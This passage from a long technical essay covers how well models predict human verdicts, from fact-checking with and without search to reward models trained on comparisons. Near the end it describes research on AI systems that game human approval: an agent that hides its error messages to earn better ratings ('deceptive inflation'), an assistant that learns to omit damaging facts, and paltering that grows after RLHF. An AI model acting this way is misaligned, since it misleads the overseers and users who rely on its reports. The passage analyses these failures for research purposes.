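These faults limit what we can learn from the experiment about fast judgments. Fast judgments also had only a small role in the test, because the researchers removed the person's own fast answer in about 80% of test cases. The comparison between the two models that were given the truth is more reliable, because it doesn't depend on differences between users or on a gap between fast and slow judgments.

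Evans and colleagues thought that a language model good enough to predict the truth could improve on their results. By their figures, a model that knew the truth and people's average response to it would improve the result on political claims only slightly, from 0.123 to 0.112. A model that also recognised which claims people find hard could do better.

### Language models with and without search

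Several studies from 2025 and 2026 test much stronger language models, comparing their verdicts on a claim with and without evidence. Most use professional fact-checkers' published verdicts as the correct answers, so they come close to measuring how well a model predicts a slow judgment. The difference between the two conditions roughly shows how much evidence the claim's text lacks.

The largest difference comes from DeVerna, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Require Curated Context for Reliable Political Fact-Checking*. They asked models to rate 6,137 PolitiFact claims on PolitiFact's six-point scale. Given only the claim and its source, OpenAI's GPT-4o chose the right label 27% of the time. The reasoning model o1, also without search, reached 42%. A version of GPT-4o with web search reached 77%, and GPT-4o with summaries of PolitiFact's articles reached 86%. DeVerna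 and colleagues conclude that the main limit is access to the right information, not reasoning.

Their figures are inflated, because the summaries included PolitiFact's verdict, and 46% of the search model's answers linked to the PolitiFact article that rated the claim. A model can repeat a verdict it finds without using the evidence. *Towards Automated Fact-Checking of Real-World Claims* (2025) describes one precaution, which is to exclude well-known fact-checking sites from the search, along with any snippet containing words such as "debunk". This left 667 claims with no evidence.

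Lu and Setiawan (2026), in *No Hindsight for LLM Fact-Checkers*, removed fact-checking sites and also tried to date every remaining page. They asked the open model Qwen3-14B whether each of 2,513 claims from AVeriTeC, a public collection of real claims with verdicts and web evidence, was supported or refuted. It was right 75.3% of the time with no evidence, 78.2% with evidence dated no later than the claim, and 84.4% with all the evidence. A model that always answered "refuted" would have been right about two-thirds of the time.

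In these results, evidence adds about nine percentage points, and only three of them come from pages known to be as old as the claim. Lu and Setiawan treat the other six mainly as an unfair advantage, since a fact-checker checking the claim when it was made could not have read later pages. They add that part of the gain comes from pages they could not date, and that 54% of the claims had no datable earlier evidence. For predicting a slow judgment, though, the relevant date is that of the verdict. A fact-checker who works on a claim for a week can use whatever appears during that week, and this evidence is missing from the predictor's input in the sense used here.

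The no-evidence score still reflects some evidence, because the model learned about events during training. Lu and Setiawan tested this by replacing names, places and dates with placeholders. The share of true claims that the model classified as true fell from 42% to 13%. For the claim that Russia had developed a COVID-19 vaccine, its probability of "true" fell from 1.00 to 0.00. GPT-2-XL, an older model whose training text ended in 2017, before nearly all of the events, showed no such drop. A language model's instant answer can therefore draw on facts that are not in the text, so comparing scores with and without search understates how much information the text lacks.

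A model's memory cannot supply facts that changed after its training ended. *Retrieved but Not Read* (2026) collected such facts, and without search, GPT-5.6 Luna, a recent OpenAI model, answered only 24 of 103 open questions correctly. *FACT5* (Chowdhury, Fang and Muresan, 2025) used 150 statements that fact-checkers had rated on a five-point scale between January 2024 and January 2025. Web search cut the squared error from 2.3 to 1.3 for Gemini 1.5 Flash and from 3.7 to 1.6 for the smaller Mistral 7B. The system also broke each statement into simpler claims, so better reasoning may explain part of the gain. The scores also leave out statements that a model labeled unverifiable.

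*ClaimCheck* (2025) reports a bigger gap on AVeriTeC than Lu and Setiawan found. Qwen3-4B scored 52.0% with no evidence, while a fact-checking system built around it, with live web search, scored 76.4%. GPT-4o, a much larger model, scored only 53.2% without evidence.

Search does not always deliver the missing evidence. In the study by DeVerna and colleagues, Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash scored 29% with search and 32% without, and it almost never cited a source. In *How Robust Are Automated Fact-Checking Systems?*, Usmanova, Iklassov and colleagues (2026) gave the same model the same prompt with and without retrieved documents. For Llama 70B, an open model from Meta, the documents raised accuracy by 7 points on AVeriTeC. They lowered it by 19 points on social-media posts about climate change, where the system searched 394,000 scientific abstracts and irrelevant ones misled the model. Replacing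 the retrieved documents with ones that human annotators had marked as relevant raised accuracy by 14 to 22 points across two models and four datasets. The measured effect of search therefore depends on how well the search engine finds relevant documents, as well as on the missing evidence.

Supplying the right evidence directly avoids that problem, and how much this helps depends heavily on the kind of claim. Bernardelle, Civelli and colleagues (2026) supplied such evidence to five open models on three datasets in *Context Shapes LLMs Retrieval-Augmented Fact-Checking Effectiveness*.

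| Dataset | Accuracy from the claim alone | Accuracy with the right evidence | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| FEVEROUS | 61–64% | 76–82% | 14–20 |
| ClimateFEVER | 72–83% | 79–85% | 1–8 |
| HOVER | 53–64% | 61–65% | 1–10 |

The small gains on the last two datasets probably have different causes. On ClimateFEVER, which contains claims about climate change, the models already did well from the claim alone, so they seem to have already learned much of the evidence or inferred it from the wording. HOVER's claims require a reader to combine facts from several documents. The models remained weak on these claims even when given all the evidence, which suggests that they lacked the reasoning ability to use it.

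## What a single predicted verdict hides

Many predictors report only one number or label for each case, and which one is best depends on how errors are penalised. *Making and Evaluating Point Forecasts* (Gneiting, 2009) cites a warning by Engelberg, Manski and Williams that if forecasters are asked for a "best prediction" and nobody defines "best", some may report the mean of the outcomes they consider possible, others the median and others the most likely outcome.

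Gneiting's simulation shows how misleading the resulting comparisons can be. Three forecasters predict the daily value of a volatile asset 100,000 times. The statistician knows the process that generates the values and reports the true mean each day. The optimist always predicts 5, and the pessimist always predicts 0.05. The statistician has the lowest squared error, but the pessimist has the lowest absolute error, the distance between forecast and outcome (0.96 against the statistician's 0.97). The optimist has the lowest relative error, which divides that distance by the forecast. A fourth forecaster, who has the statistician's knowledge and adapts the forecast to each penalty, matches or beats all three on every measure. Gneiting concludes that anyone who wants a single-number forecast should announce the penalty in advance or name the feature of the distribution they want.

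### Mean, median and most likely verdict

The mean gives the lowest average squared error. To prove this, write *r* for the report and *m* for the mean of the verdict *V*:

E[(*V* − *r*)²] = E[(*V* − *m*)²] + 2(*m* − *r*) E[*V* − *m*] + (*m* − *r*)²

= Var(*V*) + (*m* − *r*)²

The middle term vanishes because *V* − *m* averages to zero. The variance doesn't depend on the report, so the best choice is *r* = *m*.

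If the penalty is absolute error, the best prediction is the median, the value with half the probability on either side. Raising the prediction slightly moves it closer to every verdict above it and further from every verdict below, so raising it reduces the expected error as long as more of the probability lies above. If every wrong guess gets the same penalty, the best prediction is the mode, the most likely verdict.

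Lukasik, Narasimhan and colleagues (2024), in *Regression-aware Inference with LLMs*, give the example of a language model that predicts the star rating attached to a short review of a keyboard. It puts the chance of one star at 30%, three stars at 30% and five stars at 40%. Each possible report is best on one measure:

| Report | Chance of being wrong | Average absolute error | Average squared error |
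|---|---|---|---|
| 5 (most likely) | 60% | 1.80 | 6.00 |
| 3 (median) | 70% | 1.40 | 2.80 |
| 3.2 (mean) | 100% | 1.44 | 2.76 |

Counting errors makes the mode the best report only when verdicts come in separate steps, such as stars, because an exact hit on a continuous scale has probability zero. Heinrich-Mertsching and Fissler (2021), in *Is the mode elicitable relative to unimodal distributions?*, proved that no penalty makes the mode the best report for every continuous distribution, even if only those with a single peak are considered. Counting near misses as correct doesn't solve the problem, because the best report is then the centre of the interval that captures the most probability, and that centre may not be the peak.

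In the deposit dispute, the tenant gets back either 1,000 or nothing. The expected award is 580, a sum the panel never awards. The most likely verdict, which is also the median, is "upheld", but that prediction is wrong 42% of the time. Predicting 0.58 gives an expected squared error of 0.2436, which is the variance. Predicting "upheld", or 1, raises it to 0.42, because the prediction is 0.42 above the mean and adds 0.42², or 0.1764. Under absolute error the order reverses, with an expected error of 0.42 for "upheld" and 0.49 for 0.58. The 2018 experiment used squared error, which is partly why confident predictions of the truth did so badly there.

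A predictor that gives only the most likely verdict also leaves out how likely that verdict is. It answers "upheld" whether the chance is 58% or 98%. Training data can lose the same information. *Epistemic Learning from Imprecise Annotation* (2026) points out that majority voting can produce the same label whether annotators are unanimous or badly divided.

### The case for the expected verdict

An expected award of 580 is enough for anyone whose gain or loss is proportional to the award. If an investor buys a thousand claims like this one from tenants for 550 each, they cost 550,000 and bring in about 580,000, roughly what the investor would receive if every panel awarded exactly 580. A payoff of *a* + *bV* has the average *a* + *b*E[*V*], whatever the shape of the distribution. More generally, if the loss is linear in the outcome, a user can treat a calibrated mean as though it were the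 outcome itself, as *Dimension-Free Decision Calibration for Nonlinear Loss Functions* (Tang, Wu and colleagues, 2025) describes. Christiano's approval-directed agent also needs only expected verdicts, because it takes the action with the highest expected rating.

The expected verdict is also easy to learn. Each training case needs only one verdict from one judge, because minimising squared error over many cases pushes the predictor towards the mean for each input. A full distribution over a continuous scale takes far more numbers to describe. If we divide the scale into steps of one hundredth, we need a hundred probabilities for each case.

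Means are also easy to compare, as experiments with AI judges illustrate. These judges are language models that score other models' answers by assigning a probability to each possible score. The usual procedure takes the most likely score, the mode. According to *TRACT* (2025), this implicitly minimises the number of errors, so it is a poor choice for graded scores. *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (Wang, Zhang and Choi, 2025) used AI judges to pick the better of two answers, and found the mean more accurate than the mode in 92 of 120 comparisons. One reason is that modes often tie. In one test on a nine-point scale, the modes from Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model, were equal for 35% of pairs. Comparing the means identified the better answer in 69% of those pairs.

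The advantage of using the mean may be smaller for better models. When Lukasik and colleagues had models rate how similar two sentences were, using the mean lowered the typical error from 1.08 to 1.03 for their smallest model but only from 0.63 to 0.61 for their largest.

The full distribution of scores is useful even among AI judges. *JudgeMoE* (Liu, James et al., 2026) notes that two judges can both give a 4 when one puts nearly all its probability on 4 and the other spreads it across 3, 4 and 5. The paper combines the score distributions of six small judges, weighting each judge by the shape of its distribution for the answer being scored. The combined scores had a rank correlation of 0.383 with human ratings, compared with 0.304 when all six judges had equal weight. The gain over the best single judge was smaller, about 0.04 across 16 test settings. In all these experiments, the spread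 is an AI judge's uncertainty about a score, which may not match the spread of human verdicts.

### Two disputes with the same expected award

A second dispute might arise in a scheme whose panels can divide a deposit. Both sides agree that the tenant ruined a carpet, and the complaint gives its age and price. Every panel would calculate the same loss in value and return 580 of the 1,000, so the expected award is the same as in the inventory dispute.

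| | Carpet dispute | Inventory dispute |
|---|---|---|
| Expected award | 580 | 580 |
| Possible awards | 580 | 1,000 (58%) or 0 (42%) |
| Chance of at least 500 | 100% | 58% |
| Chance of at least 700 | 0% | 58% |

The figure of 580 doesn't show whether an award will cover what a tenant needs. If she needs 500 for next month's rent, she can rely on the carpet award, but she has a 42% chance of getting nothing from the inventory dispute. If she needs 700, the carpet award will certainly be too small, but she has a better than even chance of getting enough from the inventory dispute.

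Before the 1997 flood at Grand Forks, North Dakota, the long-standing forecast, according to Prairie Public's *1997 red river flood part 7* (2007), was that the Red River would crest at 49 feet, but it reached 54.11. An appendix to the National Weather Service report on the flood lists levee failures at river levels between 51.6 and 53.0 feet. Residents needed to know the chance of a crest above about 52 feet, which they could not get from a single forecast of 49. As the forecast then rose in small steps, crews kept preparing to add "just one more foot" to the levees, and the National Weather Service found that this continued until it was too late to redirect their efforts effectively to critical facilities. The forecast was also too low, so stating a range might have solved only part of the problem. Forecasters have since put more stress on uncertainty, according to MPR News' *Lessons from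 the flood* (2007).

The expected award can also mislead when errors in one direction cost more than errors in the other. Suppose the landlord must set money aside in case the panel rules for the tenant. Every 100 set aside needlessly costs 10 in lost interest, and every 100 missing costs 40 in late fees. In the carpet dispute he should set aside 580, which costs him nothing in interest or fees. If he sets aside 580 in the inventory dispute, his average cost is 0.42 × 58 + 0.58 × 168, or about 122. If he sets aside the full 1,000, his average cost is 0.42 × 100, or 42.

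Gneiting shows that with costs like these, the best report is a quantile, a value that the outcome stays at or below with a given probability. Here that probability is 40 / (40 + 10), or 80%. The right quantile changes with the costs even if the distribution stays the same. *Omnipredictors for regression and the approximate rank of convex functions* (Gopalan, Okoroafor and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a shop whose wholesale price varies from day to day. The shop should stock more when the price is low, so no single forecast of demand is right for every day.

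Real ratings contain the same kind of pair as the two disputes. Zhang and Çöltekin (2026), in *Quantifying and Predicting Disagreement in Graded Human Ratings*, describe a post joking about Donald Trump and April Fools' Day. Three people rated it 0, "not offensive", and three rated it 2, "offensive". The average is 1, which stands for "maybe", a rating that nobody gave. To separate such splits from a middling consensus, Zhang and Çöltekin propose an opposition index:

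2 × min(*P*<sub>low</sub>, *P*<sub>high</sub>) × (1 − *P*<sub>mid</sub>)

The three terms are the shares of ratings at the low end, the high end and the middle of the scale. The post scores 1, the maximum, whereas six ratings of "maybe" would score 0. The inventory dispute scores 2 × 0.42 × 1 = 0.84 and the carpet dispute scores 0. Models predicting the index from a post's text often underestimated it for the most divided posts. All six raters read the same post, so their split comes from disagreement between judges, but a hidden fact can produce the same two-peaked distribution.

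*Investigating the Nature of Disagreements on Mid-Scale Ratings* (Knupleš, Frassinelli and Schulte im Walde, 2023) examines a collection of English words, each rated by 25 people from 1 (abstract) to 5 (concrete). People tend to agree about words at the extremes, such as "cat", and to disagree about words with average ratings near the middle. A mid-scale average may therefore mean that people found a word partly concrete, or that they disagreed about it. Knupleš and colleagues advise researchers to filter or refine mid-scale words before using the ratings.

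An average near either end of a scale leaves less room for hidden disagreement. On a scale from 0 to 1, *V*² is never larger than *V*, so a verdict with mean *m* has a variance of at most *m* − *m*². This limit is about 0.02 for a mean of 0.98 and 0.2436 for a mean of 0.58. With awards measured in thousands, the carpet dispute has a variance of zero and the inventory dispute has the largest variance its mean allows.

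### Why a yes-or-no verdict is special

A verdict coded as 0 or 1 always reaches that limit, because *V*² equals *V*. Its mean is the probability of a 1, so the mean determines the whole distribution.

It follows that the expected verdict is enough for any decision that depends only on which verdict the panel reaches, even if some mistakes are worse than others. *Omnipredictors* (2021) builds on the fact that, with yes-or-no outcomes, the best action under any loss function depends only on the conditional mean. Suppose a tenant has a 58% chance of winning, and wrongly telling her she will win is three times as harmful as wrongly telling her she will lose. The expected harm is 0.42 × 3 = 1.26 for predicting a win and 0.58 × 1 = 0.58 for predicting a loss, so her adviser should predict a loss even though a win is more likely. Predicting a win is better only when its chance exceeds 75%, which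 an adviser who had heard only "upheld" could not check.

A real predictor may not know the true probability for each input, but calibration provides part of the same guarantee. *Efficient Calibration for Decision Making* (2025) explains that a user who acts on perfectly calibrated probabilities will, on average, lose exactly what the forecasts imply. No other rule based on those forecasts alone would do better, though one that used more information might.

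A reader cannot tell from the number 0.58 why the verdict is uncertain. Suppose that in a third dispute the tenant encloses the inventory with the complaint, and the only question is whether a stain counts as normal wear. Panels with the complete file uphold 58% of such complaints. The forecast is again 0.58 and the variance again 0.2436, but now all of the variance comes from disagreement among judges. Asking about the inventory would greatly reduce the uncertainty in the original dispute, but no missing fact could improve the forecast in this one.

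Converting the forecast into another measure of uncertainty does not help, since any measure calculated from 0.58 alone is the same for both disputes. *Decomposing LLM-Judge Uncertainty to Target Expert Labels* (2026) makes a similar point about the related problem of distinguishing disagreement among experts from ignorance about what they think. Entropy depends only on the shape of the predicted distribution, not on how much evidence supports it. When the amount of evidence varies between cases, ranking them by entropy can even give the reverse of ranking them by how much the model would learn from an expert's label.

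A forecast near the middle can also come from a predictor whose training data included no similar case. *Interpretable Uncertainty Routing Separating Emotion Ambiguity from Distribution Shift* (2026) studied this problem in software that reads facial expressions. Such software should treat a face that people find ambiguous differently from an image unlike anything in its training data. A single uncertainty score with one cut-off groups the two together, so the study used two scores.

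## Using predicted verdicts to train or choose an AI system's answers

Chatbot developers already use predicted human verdicts at a very large scale. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), annotators see two answers to the same prompt and pick the better one. A reward model, usually a modified language model, learns from these choices to score any answer. Developers then train the chatbot to write answers that score highly, or have it write several and keep the one with the highest score. The reward model's input is the prompt and an answer, and its scores predict which of two answers a person would pick.

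A reward model's score is not, in general, an expected rating like the one Christiano's approval-directed agent maximises.

### From comparisons to scores

Most reward models rely on the Bradley–Terry model, which turns the difference between two scores into a probability. If answers *a* and *b* have scores *u*(*a*) and *u*(*b*), the chance that a person prefers *a* is

P(*a* beats *b*) = 1 / (1 + e<sup>−(*u*(*a*) − *u*(*b*))</sup>)

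Two answers with equal scores each have a 50% probability of being chosen. A lead of 1 raises the higher-scoring answer's probability to 73%, and a lead of 2 raises it to 88%. The training penalty for each recorded choice is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to that choice, so training moves the scores towards values that make the recorded choices likely.

The model assumes that everyone judges on the same underlying scale and that disagreement is random error. It rates two answers as equally good if votes between them split evenly, whatever the reason.

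### Hidden context and the Borda count

*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) uses the term "hidden context" for anything that affects the feedback but is not given to the reward model. Besides missing evidence, this includes who the annotator is, which instructions they followed, and passing lapses of judgment.

In the paper's main example, a company trains a chatbot to help American students apply to college. The company asks customers whether they want to see information about the Pell Grant, a federal aid programme for low-income students. Most customers come from richer families and would rather see something else, and the reward model never receives a customer's income, so the chatbot learns to mention the grant less.

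Suppose that including the grant information in an answer lowers utility by 1 unit for 80% of users, because it wastes their time, and raises it by 10 for the other 20%, who are poorer students. The average effect is 0.8 × (−1) + 0.2 × 10 = +1.2, so including the information does more good than harm. But the answer loses 80% of its comparisons with one that leaves the grant out, and the Bradley–Terry model scores it 1.39 lower. It would lose just as often if each poorer student gained 1,000, because the comparisons don't measure how much anyone gains.

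Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that comparison training ranks more than two answers by Borda count. An answer's Borda count is its average chance of being preferred to another answer.

In *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) give a short proof that training assigns higher scores to answers with higher Borda counts, where an answer's Borda count is its average win rate against the other answers. Once training has found the best scores, a small change to one answer's score no longer improves the fit. This requires the answer's predicted average win rate to equal its actual one. Since the predicted win rate rises with the score, an answer with a higher Borda count must also have a higher score. Halpern and colleagues trace the equality between predicted and actual win rates to Ernst Zermelo's 1929 work on ranking players in tournaments.

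Losing to the majority is not the only way for a good answer to end up with a low score. Siththaranjan and colleagues constructed a case with three answers in which every majority vote agrees with the average utilities and the Borda count still does not:

| Answer | Utility for 60% of people | For the next 30% | For the last 10% | Average utility | Average chance of beating another answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
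| *a* | 10 | 0 | 0 | 6.0 | 60% |
| *b* | 3 | 3 | 1 | 2.8 | 65% |
| *c* | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2.0 | 25% |

Answer *a* beats each of the others with 60% of the vote and has by far the highest average utility. Answer *b* still scores higher than *a* because it beats *c* 90% of the time.

The Borda count averages people's rankings of the answers and ignores how strongly they feel. This harms the low-income students, but Siththaranjan and colleagues point out that it also limits the influence of people with extreme preferences, which could be dangerous to satisfy.

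The theorem describes an ideal case with unlimited comparisons of randomly chosen pairs and a score for each answer that can vary freely. Real reward models compute all their scores from shared parameters, and Halpern and colleagues describe a proof that this sharing can make a simple linear model rank one answer above another that every annotator prefers. Many developers also replace a split vote with the majority's choice before training. In the ideal case, this produces Copeland's voting rule instead, which ranks answers by how many others they beat by majority. Copeland's rule would put *a* first in the table but would still reject the grant information.

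### When comparisons recover the average

Ranking by Borda count agrees with ranking by average utility if hidden context shifts each answer's utility from its average by an independent random amount, drawn from the same distribution for every answer. Normal and uniform distributions both qualify. The grant example does not meet this condition because people's reactions to the grant information vary much more than their reactions to an answer without it.

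In general, no method can even rank answers by their average value from comparisons alone. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove this with two imaginary populations. In both, answer *a* is worth 0 to everyone. In the first, answer *b* is worth 3 to half the people and −1 to the rest, so its average is +1. In the second, *b* is worth 1 to half and −3 to the rest, so its average is −1. Half the people prefer *b* in both populations, so any method must give the same ranking for both, and that ranking is wrong for at least one of them.

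If people could report their utilities as numbers instead, a model trained with squared error would learn the averages.

Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, calculated how much average utility can be lost in the worst case when a chatbot is trained on users' comparisons of answers. They assume that each user's choices follow a Bradley–Terry model based on that user's utilities, which lie between 0 and 1. A parameter β sets how reliably users pick the answer they value more. At β = 5, a user picks an answer worth 1 over an answer worth 0 more than 99% of the time. Even then, for any method that uses one comparison per user, there are cases where the best achievable average utility is about 2.5 times what the method obtains. For large β, the worst-case ratio for RLHF is at least about twice the lowest that any method can guarantee. RLHF's ratio can grow exponentially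 with β if the chatbot must also stay close to its original version, as developers usually require. An alternative called Nash learning doesn't score individual answers, but trains a chatbot to win comparisons against other possible versions of itself. For large β, its worst-case ratio is essentially the lowest possible.

### Distributional preference learning

Siththaranjan and colleagues propose distributional preference learning, in which the model outputs a distribution of utilities for each answer instead of one score. A wide distribution suggests that hidden context strongly affects how people judge the answer. Its mean-and-variance form describes each answer by a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ, while its categorical form assigns a probability to each of ten evenly spaced utilities.

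Both forms learn from ordinary comparisons. The model calculates the chance that a utility drawn from one answer's distribution exceeds a utility drawn from the other's, and the penalty is again the negative logarithm of the probability given to the actual choice. In the mean-and-variance form, the penalty when a person prefers *a* to *b* is

−log Φ( (μ<sub>*a*</sub> − μ<sub>*b*</sub>) / √(σ<sub>*a*</sub>² + σ<sub>*b*</sub>²) )

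where Φ(*t*) is the chance that a standard normal variable is below *t*. The categorical form adds up the probabilities of all pairs of utilities in which *a* has the higher one, counting ties as half.

To measure how much hidden context matters in a whole dataset, they use

*r*² = Var(μ) / (Var(μ) + E[σ²])

This is the law of total variance again. Var(μ) is the variance of the means across answers, and E[σ²] is the average variance within a single answer, so 1 − *r*² is the share of the total variance that the model attributes to hidden context.

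The researchers tested the method on a public dataset from Anthropic. Annotators had chosen the more helpful and honest of two chatbot answers in one part of the dataset, and the less harmful answer in the other. A reward model trained on both parts is not given the objective behind each choice, but it could infer the objective from the prompt because many prompts in the harmlessness part were attempts to provoke bad behaviour. The researchers therefore had GPT-3.5 relabel a random half of the data according to the opposite objective, which increased the effect of the hidden context.

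The mean-and-variance model had an *r*² of 0.89 on the helpfulness data and 0.77 on the harmlessness data, but only 0.53 on the mixture. The categorical model had values of 0.63, 0.53 and 0.41. Both models detected the mixture, but *r*² values are comparable only within the same model, because a value of 0.53 came from the mixture with the first model but from the harmlessness data alone with the second.

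The distributions also allow a risk-averse rule for choosing answers, which ranks them by their first percentile. Suppose a refusal has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and a helpful but dangerous answer has a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 3. The dangerous answer has the higher mean, but its first percentile is about −6, compared with −2.3 for the refusal, so the rule picks the refusal.

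Siththaranjan and colleagues tried this on 187 pairs of answers to jailbreak prompts, which are designed to trick a chatbot into giving harmful answers. Each pair had one safe answer and one harmful one. They also checked how often each model picked the more helpful answer to ordinary prompts.

| Reward model | Training data | Prefers the harmful answer | Picks the more helpful answer |
|---|---|---|---|
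| Standard | Helpfulness | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Standard | Harmlessness | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Standard | Mixed | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Mean and variance | Mixed | 30.5% | 68.4% |
| Mean and variance, risk-averse | Mixed | 20.3% | 66.4% |
| Categorical | Mixed | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| Categorical, risk-averse | Mixed | 13.4% | 66.2% |

The risk-averse categorical model ranked the harmful answer higher in about 25 pairs, compared with 47 for the standard model, but lost two percentage points of accuracy on helpfulness. All of the improvement came from the cautious rule, because both distributional models ranked harmful answers higher more often than the standard model did when they used mean scores. The test evaluated only the reward models and did not train a chatbot with them.

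### What the distributions leave out

A separate distribution for each answer does not record which annotators like which answers. Bahlous-Boldi, Ding and colleagues (2024) raise this objection for tasks with several steps in *Pareto Optimal Learning from Preferences with Hidden Context*. Suppose that steps A and B each give 1 to everyone in the first of two equally large groups and 0 to everyone in the second, while step C does the reverse. All three steps have the same distribution, half 1 and half 0. Doing A then B benefits only the first group, while doing B then C benefits both groups equally, but the distributions are the same for both plans.

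Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues say this is not a problem for a chatbot choosing a single answer, where the risk depends only on that answer's distribution. But the model can learn the wrong distribution, because the loss function treats the utilities of two answers as independent even though the same annotator judges both. For example, if lenient annotators would rate two answers 8 and 7, and harsh ones would rate them 3 and 2, everyone prefers the first. The model then learns that the first answer is clearly better and that each answer's ratings vary little, although they vary by 5 points.

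An alternative is to learn a set of reward functions, each of which fits a compatible group of preferences. The algorithm goes through the recorded choices in random order. At each choice, it discards the candidate functions that disagree, unless that would discard all of them. Repeating this with new orders and small random changes produces a varied set. On jailbreak prompts, the harmful answer got the higher average score across the set 17.6% of the time, compared with 15.0% for a cautious version. The method does better than the standard model but not the risk-averse categorical one.

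Fang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance*, examine a different weakness of the mean-and-variance form. Doubling every mean and every standard deviation leaves all the predicted choices unchanged, so comparisons cannot determine the scale. This has no effect on *r*² if the scale is the same for every prompt. But annotators compare only answers to the same prompt, so the scale could differ between prompts without changing any predicted choice. *ResponseRank* (2025), which learns how strong preferences are from additional signals, similarly notes that if people compare poems only with poems and code only with code, their choices don't show how a poem's utility compares with a program's.

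Fang and colleagues add two yes-or-no labels for each answer, one for whether its quality exceeds a low threshold and one for whether it exceeds a higher threshold. If the thresholds are 0 and 1, and an answer has an 84% chance of passing the first and a 50% chance of passing the second, the only normal distribution that fits has a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 1. In one of their tests, a mean-and-variance model without these labels picked the better answer 73% of the time, about the same as a Bradley–Terry model at 72%. Adding the labels raised the mean-and-variance model's accuracy to between 78% and 82%. The labels came from other AI models, so some of the gain may reflect what those models had already learned about quality.

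Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026), in *What Does Disagreement Mean?*, show that a 50–50 split between two answers fits at least three situations: each annotator chooses at random, half of them firmly prefer each answer, or everyone considers the answers tied but has to pick one. Asking the same people again helps distinguish the first two, because people with firm preferences repeat their first choice, whereas random choosers contradict themselves half the time. Offering a "no preference" option reveals the ties. Saravanan and colleagues tested these methods only on simulated data. Halpern and colleagues describe a related result, that two comparisons from each annotator can, under some assumptions, reveal the mix of annotator types.

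Xing (2026), in *Attention Limited Reward Learning*, adds another explanation, which matters most for slow judgments. Annotators have little time, and may not notice that a fluent answer contains a subtle error. Xing writes the log odds of a choice, the quantity that Bradley–Terry scores have to match, as

η + βΔ

Here Δ is the difference in value that the person would see after considering all the relevant information, β measures attention to that difference, and η is a default tendency, such as a liking for a familiar format. If η is zero, the vote splits 52.5% to 47.5% both when Δ is 0.1 and β is 1 and when Δ is 2 and β is 0.05. The vote can therefore be nearly even when a slow judgment would find a large difference. More votes of the same kind do not help to separate attention from value. Xing suggests that response times might help, because in a study of visual comparisons they carried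 information that the choices lacked about the size of the difference.

### How optimisation spoils a prediction

All these models learn from answers that already exist. Once a chatbot trains on a reward model's scores, its answers change, and the relation between what an answer omits and how good it is may no longer hold.

The 1,000 deposit disputes described earlier show how this happens. In 400 of them the complaint does not mention an inventory, and in 540 it mentions a signed one. Suppose the other 60 complaints state that none exists. A good predictor gives the first group a 58% chance of success, the second 10%, and the third 90%. Its average forecast is 0.4 × 0.58 + 0.54 × 0.1 + 0.06 × 0.9 = 0.34, which matches the 340 complaints that the panels uphold.

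Tenants then start using an AI writing assistant trained to raise the predicted chance of success. Deleting a mention of a signed inventory raises the forecast from 0.10 to 0.58, so the assistant learns to leave inventories out. None of the 1,000 complaints now mentions an inventory, but only 300 come from disputes without one. When a complaint doesn't mention an inventory, the chance that none exists has fallen from 0.6 to 0.3, and the true chance of success from 0.58 to 0.34. The predictor was trained on the old complaints and still forecasts 0.58.

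The panels look for the inventory regardless of what the complaint contains, so they still uphold 340 complaints. The average forecast has risen from 0.34 to 0.58, but no more tenants win than before.

A more selective assistant would make silence about the inventory even more misleading. A complaint stating that no inventory exists gets a forecast of 0.90, so the assistant would include that statement whenever it was true. The only complaints that didn't mention an inventory would then come from tenants who had signed one, and those complaints would succeed 10% of the time.

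Forecasting the whole distribution does not prevent this, because a 58–42 split is as out of date as a mean of 0.58. Ranking by the first percentile would remove the reward for leaving out the inventory, but it would also rank strong and weak complaints equally, because that percentile is "rejected" whether the chance of success is 10%, 58% or 90%.

*When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) analyses a similar problem in RLHF, where the human evaluator sees only part of what an AI system did. In one example, an AI agent installs software and can hide its error messages. A user who sees no error cannot tell whether the agent hid a failed installation or left the computer untouched. If the user assumes the best, hiding errors earns a higher rating than showing them. Lang and colleagues call this "deceptive inflation", where the system's performance looks better than it is.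 They also define "overjustification", where the system gives up some actual performance to make a good impression. They prove that if what the evaluator sees depends only on what happened, training can go wrong only through at least one of these.

The problem disappears in Lang and colleagues' model if the evaluator knows exactly how the system behaves and reasons perfectly from that knowledge, though they consider such knowledge unrealistic. Similarly, a predictor with information about the writing assistant's habit would forecast 0.34.

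*Machine Bullshit*, a 2025 study of real language models, measured the harm from paltering, which means misleading people with selected true statements. Paltering lowered a measure of the user's benefit by an estimated 0.49 before RLHF and by 0.89 after, when it was the most harmful of the four kinds of misleading language in the study. This fits the idea that training on human approval encourages harmful omissions, although the figures don't explain why the harm increased.

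The remedy depends on who doesn't know the missing fact. In the software example the human evaluator doesn't know it, so more ratings from the same evaluator would repeat the mistake. The deposit panel finds out about the inventory, so retraining the predictor on the panel's verdicts for the assistant's complaints would lower the forecast from 0.58 to 0.34. The new forecast would stay accurate only until the assistant changed which facts it leaves out.

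## Predicting the whole distribution of verdicts

One probability can describe a yes-or-no verdict. PolitiFact's six ratings need five probabilities, because the six must sum to one, and an award of any sum up to 1,000 needs some other description. How a model produces these numbers determines what training data it needs and which mistakes it tends to make.

### A probability for each verdict

When the list of possible verdicts is short, the usual method is to compute a score for each one and turn the scores into probabilities with the softmax function. If verdict *k* has the score *s*<sub>*k*</sub>, its probability is

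*q*<sub>*k*</sub> = e<sup>*s*<sub>*k*</sub></sup> / Σ<sub>*j*</sub> e<sup>*s*<sub>*j*</sub></sup>

Scores of 0.32 for "upheld" and 0 for "rejected" give probabilities of 58% and 42%. As with reward models, the training penalty for each past case is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the recorded verdict. The model needs many cases to train on, but only one verdict for each.

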